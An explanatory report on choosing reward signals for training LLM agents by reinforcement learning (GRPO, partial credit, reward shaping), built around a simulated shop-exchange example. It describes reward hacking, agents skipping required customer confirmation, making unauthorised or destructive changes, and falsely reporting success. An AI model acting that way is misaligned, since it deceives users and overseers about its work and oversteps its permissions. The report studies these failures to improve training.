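# Choosing the reward signal for training AI agents by reinforcement learning: binary success, graded scores, human preference and safety objectives

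## What is an outcome signal, and what does it do in training?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the model so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. Developers of large language models first used it to fit chatbots' answers to human preferences, and later to improve reasoning on problems with checkable answers. They now also use it to train agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a code interpreter or a shop's order database and reading the results. An agent may take dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether the task went well, and the score it receives at that point is called the outcome signal.

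### Trajectories, policies and the objective

A trajectory, or rollout, is one complete attempt at a task. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write it as an alternating sequence:

$$\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T)$$

Here $o_0$ is the task prompt, each $a_t$ is something the agent outputs (a tool call, a message, a final answer), and each later $o_t$ is what the environment returns. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) gives an example from TextWorld, a family of text adventure games. The agent outputs "go south", and the game returns text saying that the agent is standing in front of a garden. Each output is a string of tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time.

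The policy is the model in training, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next output. It is usually written $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, where $a_t$ is the next output, $h_t$ is everything that has happened so far, and $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. The policy samples its outputs from these probabilities, so two runs on the same task usually give different trajectories, and training works by comparing them.

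The outcome signal $R(\tau)$ is a number attached to the whole trajectory. The aim of training is to make its average as high as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$$

Nothing else about the trajectory enters this objective. Developers may also want an agent to be honest and follow the rules, but the objective reflects this only if $R$ changes when the agent lies or breaks a rule. Usually the agent receives one score when the interaction ends and zero before that. Some environments also give rewards along the way. Wang and Ammanabrolu found that rewards at every turn sped up training, though performance and stability then depended heavily on the algorithm.

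### From a score to a change in behaviour

To raise $J$, the training algorithm needs to know in which direction to nudge the parameters. The policy gradient gives that direction:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

Each term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the parameter change that would make action $a_t$ more likely in that situation. The formula adds up these changes over the trajectory and multiplies the total by the score. A high score therefore pushes up the probability of every action in the trajectory, including any that contributed nothing, while a trajectory that scores zero contributes no change.

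*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula in a few lines. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$. The algorithm therefore needs no model of the environment. It also doesn't need to differentiate $R$, which enters only as a multiplier, so $R$ can come from a program that runs tests, a language model with a checklist, or a person who picks the answer they prefer.

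Raw scores are a noisy training signal, though. If every attempt at an easy task scores between 0.8 and 1, the formula makes all of them more likely, and the differences between them show only after many samples. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the policy's usual score on that task. Subtracting it does not change the gradient on average, because probabilities sum to one and a constant weight on every action therefore cancels out. The score minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it is positive for attempts that went better than usual and negative for those that went worse.

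An older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), gets its baseline from a second trained model, the critic, which is typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same task and uses the group's own average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s}$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and $\bar{R}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. The result $A_i$ is the group-relative advantage. In the original experiments, each group was 64 answers to one mathematics question, and every token of answer $i$ received the same $A_i$.

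Suppose an agent makes eight attempts, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and two pass. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each pass an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one attempt passes, it gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation thus strengthens the training update toward rare successes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that questions nearly all attempts get right, or nearly all get wrong, receive larger advantages.

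Only differences in score within the group matter. Adding a point to every score, or doubling every score, leaves the advantages unchanged. Two attempts with equal scores get equal advantages, even if they differ in every other way. How much the model can learn from a group therefore depends on the group's size and how varied its scores are, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. A group whose scores are all equal produces no gradient.

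### Staying near a reference model

Many training runs add a second term to the objective, which charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning began:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of the logarithm of $\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy gives high probability to outputs that were improbable under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) write in *A Comedy of Estimators* that the penalty is meant to keep the model's language from drifting, its earlier abilities from eroding, and its behaviour from over-fitting the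 reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emphasises over-fitting, because a policy that maximises only a learned reward may exploit that reward's errors.

How much protection does this give? For a single answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the penalty as tilting the reference policy toward high-reward responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, one of the values that Shah and colleagues tried, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds at the optimum by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Training usually stops well short of that optimum. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy for a given reward, but it doesn't correct wrong scores. The same factor applies whether an answer earned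 its point or got it through a flaw in the scoring.

The penalty is also optional. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, leaves it out. Those who keep it have to be careful about where they add it. In Shah and colleagues' experiments with one common way of estimating the penalty, training collapsed when they added the estimate to the reward but remained stable when they added it to the loss, which the algorithm minimises.

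### What is scored, who scores it, and how credit spreads

Designing a training signal involves three questions that are easy to run together.

- *What is scored?* It may be the final state of a database, the last message to the customer, the whole transcript, or several of these at once.
- *Who or what scores it?* A verifier is a program or model that decides whether, or how far, the agent did the task. The scorer can also be a judge model (a language model prompted to grade another model's work), a reward model (a model trained on human comparisons to predict which behaviour people prefer), or a person.
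- *How does credit spread over the steps?* GRPO gives every step of a trajectory the same advantage. Other methods try to work out which steps deserved it.

How credit is spread across an agent's actions can make a large difference. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the final score unchanged but gave more credit to actions that had changed a fact the verifier checks. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, a small model trained this way completed 81.7% of tasks, against 56.8% with plain GRPO. The method is deliberately restricted from adding any preference that the verifier did not already contain. Better credit helps an agent reach the target sooner, but the target itself depends on what is scored and who scores it. This report focuses on those two choices and discusses how credit is spread only where it changes the comparison between signals.

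Any score is a measurable proxy for what the designers want. A verifier can accept a bad trajectory (a false positive) or reject a good one (a false negative). A false positive matters more in training than in a one-off exam, because the policy gradient makes the behavior that earned the score more frequent. Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) describes how this typically happens with learned rewards. A large policy quickly finds shortcuts in the reward model, and its measured performance rises while its true performance falls.

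### The running example: an exchange at a shop

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent that serves customers of a simulated shop or airline. A language model plays the customer. The agent has tools for reading and changing the database, and a policy document with rules, such as getting the customer's explicit confirmation before changing an order. At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct final state and whether the agent's messages contained the required information. The reward is 1 if both conditions are met and 0 otherwise.

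From here on, the example is a simplified task of this kind. A customer has received a blue water bottle and wants to exchange it for the same bottle in black, which is in stock. The shop's rules require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before making any exchange. Four attempts turn out as follows.

| Rollout | What the agent does | Task done | Confirmation obtained | Honest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
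| A | Finds the black bottle, asks, gets a yes, makes the exchange and reports it | yes | yes | yes |
| B | Makes the same exchange without asking and reports it | yes | no | yes |
| C | Asks, gets a yes, writes the wrong colour into the order and reports that the black bottle is on its way | no | yes | no |
| D | Finds no replacement, says truthfully that it found none, and stops | no | not needed, since it changed nothing | yes |

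A shop manager would presumably want A. Most managers would prefer D to C, because the customer in D knows what happened and can try again, while the customer in C will receive the wrong bottle.

A check of the final state passes A and B and fails C and D. It can't distinguish A from B because their final databases are identical. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for a good episode, since the agent might have acted without confirmation. Li and colleagues list ways a τ-bench exchange of a keyboard and a thermostat can fail (no confirmation, an unavailable item, a thermostat for the wrong smart-home system, a forgotten keyboard) and write that a single final score would give all of them zero. For the missing confirmation, that is true only if the verifier checks for it. Under the original database comparison, a correct exchange without confirmation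 can earn a reward of 1.

Many successful rollouts share B's general defect. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) ran three models on τ-bench and used GPT-5 to check their successes for violations along the way: breaking or misstating a shop or airline rule, misreporting data, claiming actions that never happened, or ignoring the customer's wishes or questions. At least one violation occurred in about 27% of GPT-5's successes and 78% of Mistral-Large-3's in the airline domain. In the shop domain, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on plain success (68% to 61%) but fell behind it when only successes without violations counted (16% to 27%). The researchers read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had flagged and confirmed about 94% of them, so few of those flags were false alarms, but it is unknown how many violations GPT-5 missed.

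The same study found errors in τ-bench's scoring. Some tasks have a legitimate solution that the designers overlooked, so the database comparison rejects it (a false negative). Sometimes the simulated customer ends the conversation in the same message that confirms an action, so the action never runs and the agent passes by accident.

A field-by-field score would give credit for each correct field in the order record. C has the right order, product, size and payment method, and only the colour is wrong, so it gets most of the credit. D wrote nothing and gets little or none. A and B remain tied because every field is correct in both.

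If the customer does the scoring from the last message alone, they may well prefer C to D, because C's message reads like A's and D's is disappointing. They would discover the mistake only when the parcel arrives, after the rating is already in the training data.

A vector with one entry for each of the last three columns (task done, confirmation obtained, honest report) separates all four rollouts. It takes more work to produce, because someone or something has to read the transcript and compare the agent's claims with its actions. Designers also have to combine the entries into one number, because $R$ in the policy gradient is a single number, and combining them can lose information. For example, if D counts as having kept the confirmation rule, counting the yeses gives D and B the same score.

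## What does an agent learn when only final success is rewarded?

A binary terminal reward is 1 if the final state passes a check and 0 otherwise. It is the usual choice for agents that write code, search the web or call tools, mainly because the check often exists already. A software project comes with tests, a search question has a known answer, and a simulated shop has a correct final database. Such a check takes few resources to run and normally gives the same result whoever runs it. Partial progress is harder to score because someone must first decide what a half-finished task is worth. Li and Shi (2026) point out in *RLVP* that judging progress is often the hard problem that the agent itself has to solve.

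The practice spread from mathematics and programming puzzles. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, learned to reason largely from simple rules that checked its final answers. Its developers gave up on process reward models, which score the intermediate steps. Li and Shi recount that the developers thought a policy would inevitably learn to exploit such a model. Other groups applied the same approach to agents. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of Search-R1, which trained a model to alternate between reasoning and web searches, and WebSailor, which extended the method to long sessions of web navigation.

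With scores of 0 and 1, the training objective has a simple meaning. The average of such a score is the probability of getting a 1:

$$J(\theta) = \Pr_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}(\tau \text{ passes the check})$$

Training therefore aims at the pass rate alone.

### When a group of attempts carries no signal

Under a pass/fail score, a group gives GRPO nothing to learn from when all its attempts pass or all of them fail. Suppose each of $G$ attempts passes independently with probability $p$. All of them pass with probability $p^G$, and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

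$$P(\text{no signal}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For $p = 0.04$ and $G = 8$, the first term is negligible and the second is $0.96^8$, or about 0.72, so the agent learns nothing from about 72% of the groups on a task this hard. At $p = 0.5$ the figure is below 1%. *DRIFT* (2026) derives the probability from the binomial distribution and notes that it is symmetric around one half. A task the agent solves 96% of the time therefore wastes as many groups as one it solves 4% of the time.

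Low pass rates are common in agent training because the tasks are long. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.9 and needs every step to be right, it succeeds 43% of the time over 8 steps, 12% over 20 and 4% over 30. *MT-EditFlow* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in image editing, where a model has to carry out a series of edits. A strict reward required all $K$ edits to succeed, so a group of $G$ attempts contained only $Gp^K$ successes on average, where $p$ is the success rate of a single edit. The researchers found that this reward gave no effective learning signal.

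The calculation is pessimistic for many agents because it assumes that one wrong step ruins the attempt. An agent that reads an error message can often correct its mistake.

The simplest remedy is to sample more attempts. With 64 attempts instead of 8, the chance of an uninformative group at $p = 0.04$ falls from 72% to 7%, but 64 long agent runs take a lot of compute. The gain can also be much smaller on a real collection of tasks. In software tasks used for *SWE-growth* (2026), increasing the group from four attempts to eight raised the share of groups with mixed results only from 49.4% to 55.3%. If every task had had the same pass rate, the share would have risen to about 75%. Many of the tasks were evidently so hard or so easy for the model that four more attempts rarely produced a different result.

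Another remedy, dynamic sampling, replaces groups whose attempts all score the same with groups from other tasks. It comes from DAPO, a variant of GRPO. *ReToolSQL* (2026) uses it to train an agent that writes database queries. For each group of 16 attempts used in the update, the training program draws 12 candidate tasks and generates 16 attempts at each, or 192 in total. *Selective Rollout* (2026) tries to reduce this computation by predicting from half-finished attempts which groups will end with equal scores.

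Filtering can't help when the agent almost never succeeds. On the hardest visual Sudoku puzzles in *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), 99.7% of the groups had no variation in their scores, and all the discarded groups were complete failures. The figure fell to 54.7% when the model was trained with a curriculum, which orders tasks by difficulty and starts with the easier ones.

*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes dropping the comparison within the group and giving every pass an advantage of +1 and every failure −1. A group in which every attempt fails then produces a gradient, but this only makes the failed attempts less likely. The group still contains no success to reinforce, so *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) treats exploration, the search for behaviour that the policy rarely tries, as the central problem on hard tasks.

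### The shop exchange under a pass/fail score

For binary scores, the group-relative advantage depends only on the share of attempts that passed. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives the formulas, with $\hat{p}$ for that share:

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\hat{p}}{\hat{p}}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}}}$$

In the running example, A and B pass and C and D fail, so the advantages are +1 and −1.

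| Rollout | Reward | Advantage | Behaviour affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1 | asking first, then making the right exchange: more likely |
| B | 1 | +1 | making the right exchange without asking: more likely |
| C | 0 | −1 | asking first, then ordering the wrong colour and reporting success: less likely |
| D | 0 | −1 | stopping with an honest report of failure: less likely |

The update reinforces B's shortcut as strongly as A's question to the customer. It also discourages asking because of C, where the agent asked properly and then made an unrelated mistake. Overall, the four rollouts make the policy more likely to skip the confirmation.

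Over many groups, accidents like C's would average out, and whether the agent learns to ask more or less often would depend on how asking affects the pass rate. Asking could raise the rate if customers catch mistakes in time, or lower it because every extra turn is another chance for something to go wrong. Li and Shi argue that breaking rules of this kind often increases apparent success, since shortcuts lead to a resolution sooner. Once the agent has become good at exchanges, most groups will contain only rollouts like A and B. These all score 1, so the agent gets no further correction on this task, however often it asks.

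C and D receive the same punishment. An honest "I found none" never passes the check here, but a made-up order occasionally does, so the agent has a reason to guess. A later section covers whether agents learn to do this.

### What a pass leaves open

The same reasoning applies to anything the check does not cover, such as efficiency. In *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026), a coding agent receives the same advantage for every patch that passes the tests, whatever the quality of the code or of the work that led to it. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) describes search agents that issued repetitive queries as training went on, because the objective did not reward efficient searching.

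A reward for final success alone also doesn't penalise side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks and checked for changes that the user had not authorised. The models reached the user's goal in 89.2% of the runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs included an unauthorised change. Some of these changes came from deliberately ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked what the user meant. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, the figure was 4.1%. The study didn't train any models, so it doesn't show where the habit came from. But a check of the goal alone would have given full marks to the successful runs with unauthorised changes, and training on that check would have reinforced this behaviour.

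The score also doesn't depend on how a failed attempt ends or how close it came to success. Fan and colleagues observe that an attempt counts as a total failure even if it goes wrong only at the last step.

### What training on success improves

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied which habits agents pick up from such training. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on tasks that included programming with feedback from unit tests, querying databases, calling functions, and crossing a grid with holes in it. A verifier scored each trajectory at the end, and GRPO compared trajectories in groups of 16.

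The researchers then compared each trained model with its starting point while varying the number of turns the agent could take. The table gives the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of eight attempts.

| Task | Quarter of the turns: before | after training | All turns: before | after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| Programming | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
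| Function calling | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| Database queries | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

With all the turns available, training helped on every task. With a quarter of the turns, the benefit disappeared, and the trained model did worse on three tasks, by margins ranging from slight to clear. The larger model lost more on some tasks. For example, its result on programming with few turns fell from 42.8% to 31.5%. Having fewer turns does not make the programming tasks impossible, because the agent submits a complete program at every turn and could in principle solve any of them with its first.

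To find the cause, Zhu and colleagues put the trained and untrained versions of Qwen3-4B in identical situations and sampled 16 next actions from each. They calculated exactly how good each grid move was and ran each candidate program against the tests. The trained model had the better actions in only 42.8% of the grid situations and 46.8% of the programming situations, and the average quality of its actions was no higher than the untrained model's.

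After an error, the result reversed. The researchers made bad moves on the grid or had a smaller model damage the program, then let both models continue. The trained model chose the better next action in 65.7% of the grid situations and 67.3% of the programming situations. It also successfully completed 51.3% of the grid attempts, against 38.6% for the untrained model, and 38.5% of the programming attempts, against 22.9%. In a separate test with 191 failed function calls, it corrected the mistake in its next action 41.4% of the time, against 27.2% for the untrained model.

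So the models had mainly become better at recovering and at keeping a long attempt going. The training curves for the programming task fit this reading, since the score for whole trajectories rose by 0.33 while the average quality of single actions fell by 0.10.

This is roughly what one would expect from the reward. The agent loses no reward for a wrong first program if it repairs the program before the turns run out, so training does little to favour getting it right the first time. Repairing mistakes also lets the agent avoid the compounding described above, where one bad step in twenty makes the attempt fail.

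It is less useful where actions are hard to undo. An agent that has sent out the wrong bottle can't correct the mistake by trying again, and Zhu and colleagues raise the same concern about financial and database operations. They did not measure side effects, rule-following or honesty.

Agents do poorly with few turns partly because of how they were trained. The researchers repeated the training without changing the reward, but varied the turn limit at random from task to task and told the agent the limit. With a quarter of the turns, agents trained this way did 7.5 percentage points better than ordinarily trained agents, on average across both models and three algorithms. The quality of their individual actions also no longer declined.

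Outcome training can make agents work longer or shorter, depending on the training tasks. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares two runs that started from the same coding model and used the same algorithm but different training tasks. After one run, the agent took 32% more turns and made 31% more tool calls on held-out tasks. After the other, it took 11% fewer turns and made 8% fewer calls. In the first run, attempts kept getting longer until about 80% of them ran out of time, and the average reward fell from a peak of 0.51 to 0.14. Extra turns did not reduce the agent's reward until it reached the time limit.

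Li and Shi trained agents on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules that had no bearing on success, such as checking a precondition before acting or not repeating a request that someone had just refused. Agents trained only on the outcome learned to solve the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. In a second experiment, with real shell commands, the researchers counted destructive actions such as deleting directories. Agents trained only on the outcome averaged 3.71 violations per episode, against 0.66 when training also penalised each violation. Task success was similar, at 12% and 10%.

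These results need some caution. The models were small, and they succeeded so rarely in the shell experiment that it can't show whether the penalty would hurt a capable agent. Li works at a company that builds agents, and a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the authors' direction. The comparison supports the claim that success-only training leaves this kind of rule-breaking in place, but it doesn't establish that the training makes agents break more rules than they did before.

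### The case for pass or fail

A strong argument for binary reward is that, if the check is right and the agent can't tamper with it, the objective is exactly the probability of doing the task. The agent gets no points for intermediate steps, so it can't raise its score by collecting them and leaving the task unfinished. A graded score has to be designed to prevent this. Binary reward also may not reduce final performance much. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), giving credit for the share of tests passed sped up early learning but did not raise final performance.

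Designers can also add conditions to the check. Each coding task in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) comes with a list of things that must not change, and changing any of them sets the whole reward to zero. That reward is otherwise graded, but the same condition would work in a binary one. In the shop, the check could require the conversation log to show that the customer said yes before any change to the order. Then only A passes, so its advantage becomes +1.73 and the other three get −0.58. B's shortcut becomes less likely, but C and D remain tied.

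However, a stricter check is harder to pass, which brings back the problem of groups without signal. If every task had Mistral-Large-3's average rates in the τ-bench shop (68% for any success, 16% for a clean one), requiring clean successes would raise the share of groups of eight attempts without signal from about 5% to 25%.

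## When does partial credit help, and when does it mislead?

Partial credit can distinguish between attempts even when every attempt in a group fails. If one broken program passes eight of ten tests and another passes two, a graded score gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and GRPO can learn from the difference. For code, designers usually use the share of tests passed as the score. For short written answers, they often use token overlap, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. Text games can award points for milestones, such as opening the door to the next room. In a simulated shop, a program can count the database fields that the agent set correctly.

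Many of these scores are averages of small pass/fail checks. With $n$ checks, where $c_i$ is 1 if check $i$ passes and 0 otherwise,

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

Training on this average and training on final success aim at different quantities:

$$J_{\text{graded}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(c_i = 1), \qquad J_{\text{binary}} = \Pr(c_1 = c_2 = \dots = c_n = 1)$$

The graded objective rises when any single check passes more often, even if other checks fail in the same attempts, while the binary objective rises only when a larger share of attempts pass every check.

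### How the best policy changes

Suppose a coding agent can write either cautious patches, which always pass nine of ten tests but fail the tenth, or ambitious patches, which pass all ten tests 60% of the time and none otherwise. If the reward is the share of tests passed, cautious patches earn 0.9 on average and ambitious ones 0.6, so the highest-scoring policy never completes a task. A binary reward for passing all ten tests favors the ambitious patches, because the averages are then 0 and 0.6.

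A bonus for finishing can restore the order. If a full pass earns $b$ extra points, ambitious patches average $0.6(1+b)$, which exceeds 0.9 once $b$ is above 0.5. But the bonus needed depends on how often ambitious patches work. If they worked only 10% of the time, it would have to be more than 8 points.

Agents seldom face such a clear choice. A program that passes more tests is usually closer to a correct one, so rewarding a higher graded score helps the agent progress toward full success. Partial credit is most likely to mislead when the last check is much harder than the others, or when trying to pass it could make the others fail. The score for doing nothing also matters. If 45 of a project's 50 tests pass before the agent changes the code, an empty patch earns 0.9. An attempt that fixes everything half the time and otherwise leaves only 25 tests passing averages only 0.75.

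Graded scores and success rates can also rank trained agents differently. In *RSPO*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models of two sizes with GRPO on WebShop, which scores a purchase by how closely it matches the request. The smaller model had the higher average score (83.3 against 78.3), but the larger one completed more tasks (68.5% against 65.1%). Results varied by several points between training runs, so this reversal may be due to chance.

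### The shop exchange with credit for each field

Suppose the program in the running example compares four fields of the exchange with the target: product, size, colour and payment method. A and B then score 1, C scores 0.75 and D scores 0. The mean is about 0.69 and the standard deviation is about 0.41.

| Rollout | Pass/fail reward | Advantage | Field score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: asks, makes the right exchange | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.76 |
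| B: makes the right exchange without asking | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.76 |
| C: orders the wrong colour, reports success | 0 | −1 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| D: finds nothing, reports that honestly | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.68 |

C's advantage is now positive. The update makes everything C did more likely, including the wrong order and the false message that the black bottle is on its way. It also makes D's honest report of failure less likely, and by more than pass/fail scoring would. A and B remain tied.

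C's advantage is positive only when its score is above the group's mean. If D had succeeded in the same way as A, the scores would be 1, 1, 1 and 0.75, and C's advantage would be −1.73, the same as under pass/fail. When a group contains only two different scores, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap between them.

Early in training, however, successes are rare. In a group of one C and three Ds, C gets +1.73 and each D gets −0.58, whereas a binary reward would give that group no gradient. Partial credit therefore has most of its effect, good or bad, while the agent is still failing. It has helped if an agent that has learned to write exchanges soon learns to get the colour right as well. If the agent instead settles on writing plausible exchanges whenever the search for a replacement goes badly, customers would have been better off with D.

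The outcome also depends on which fields the program counts. If it compared the customer's whole order record with the target, D's untouched record would match in nearly every field, and D might score about as well as C.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Researchers met this problem long before language models. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they gave the agent a shaping reward (an extra reward that guides a learner toward a distant goal) for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward whenever it headed toward the goal.

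Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a track that has four positions and a goal at the end. Every move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If each move toward the goal also earns 3 points, a step forward earns a net 2 points and a step back loses 1. An agent can then gain 1 point per round trip by going back and forth, and after enough trips it collects more than the goal is worth.

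The cure is to take the 3 points away again when the agent moves back. A round trip then costs 2 points, the same as with no bonus at all. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. Give every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the situation is. At each step, add the reward

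$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less if it is below 1. With $\gamma = 1$, the added rewards over a whole attempt of $T$ steps are

$$\big[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \big[\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last potentials remain in the sum. Every attempt at a task starts from the same $s_0$. If every attempt also ends with the same potential, which is zero by convention, the total bonus is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does. Adding the same constant to every attempt's total can't change which policy is best. With $\gamma$ below 1, each step's bonus also has to be discounted, but the intermediate potentials still cancel.

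Klassen states the same result in terms of the values of individual actions. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Potential-based shaping changes it to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Because $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action available in $s$, the actions keep their ranking. This holds for any policy, so policies that were nearly optimal before shaping remain nearly optimal.

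Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of change can make a worse policy score best unless the designer knows more about the environment. They showed how to build potentials from the distance to a goal or from subgoals, so rewards for milestones are compatible with the theorem as long as the agent loses the points when it loses the milestone and loses any remaining points when the attempt ends.

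Most partial credit for language-model agents violates that last condition. For example, an agent that stops with nine of ten tests passing keeps a reward of 0.9. To use the share of passing tests as potential-based shaping, the training program would have to add 0.9 as the tests began to pass and subtract 0.9 at the end, so an unfinished task would earn a total of zero.

In its usual form, GRPO uses only each attempt's total reward. Undiscounted potential-based shaping shifts all the totals in a group by the same amount, so the advantages don't change and the shaping has no effect. It can speed up learning only in algorithms that give different steps different credit. If a graded final score does change the GRPO update, the theorem therefore doesn't cover it, although the score may still be harmless on a particular set of tasks.

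*Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) uses the telescoping form to train models that answer questions using search and a Python interpreter. A critic estimates the probability of a correct final answer at each point where the model calls a tool or finishes reading its output. The advantage for each stretch of work between two such points is the change in that estimate. A useful search raises the estimate and earns positive credit, while a careless reading of the results lowers it. The advantages add up to the final reward minus the critic's first estimate, so the model gets feedback on its steps but no points for a half-right answer. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 35.4% on three search benchmarks, compared with 26.0% when the researchers tied each stretch's credit to the final outcome instead of the next estimate.

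### When the agent almost never succeeds

Experiments comparing graded and binary rewards have given conflicting results. The largest reported benefit from graded rewards comes from Wang and Ammanabrolu, who used GRPO to train an agent on SWE-Gym, a collection of bug fixes and feature requests from real software projects. The untrained agent scored 4%. It scored 4.2% after training with a reward for passing the full test suite, and 22% after training with a reward based on the share of tests passed.

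If the untrained agent really solved only 4% of the tasks, most groups of attempts contained no success, and binary rewards gave the agent little to learn from. The share of tests passed can still distinguish between failed attempts.

The size of the benefit is doubtful, however. The researchers evaluated the agents on only 25 tasks, so each task is worth 4 percentage points, and neither 4.2% nor 22% corresponds to a whole number of tasks. The figures could be averages over repeated attempts. But the paper describes its SWE-Gym measure as a success rate in one place and as the ratio of tests passed in another. If it is the ratio, the agent with the graded reward was tested on the same quantity it was trained to increase, and the number of tasks it fully solved may have risen much less.

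Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, using Qwen3-14B on shop tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In each of five repetitions, they collected one batch of attempts from the untrained model, scored it in different ways, and made a single training update from each set of scores. Because every version learned from the same attempts, the data can't explain the differences between them. The main measure was how far the agent met the checker's conditions on other tasks.

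| Training signal | Average result |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.522 |
| Binary success | 0.484 |
| Progress on database fields | 0.563 |
| The same progress, rounded to 0, 0.5 or 1 | 0.560 |

The graded version beat the binary one by 0.079 on average (95% confidence interval 0.009 to 0.149). The main measure gives partial credit, which could favour a graded reward, but the graded version also led on full task success, by 5.2 percentage points. The three-level score did almost as well as the continuous one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from any difference in scores among attempts that would otherwise all score zero, so a designer may not need to decide precisely what each field is worth.

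The binary update left the model worse than no training in four of the five repetitions, which is more surprising. A plausible reason is that the researchers scaled every update down to the same size. When few groups contain a mix of passes and failures, the direction of the update depends on a handful of attempts, and a poorly estimated update can do damage if it is as large as the others. Zhou and colleagues also deliberately stopped after the first step of training, because each version would then have collected its own attempts. The experiment therefore can't show whether binary training would have recovered or where either version would have ended up.

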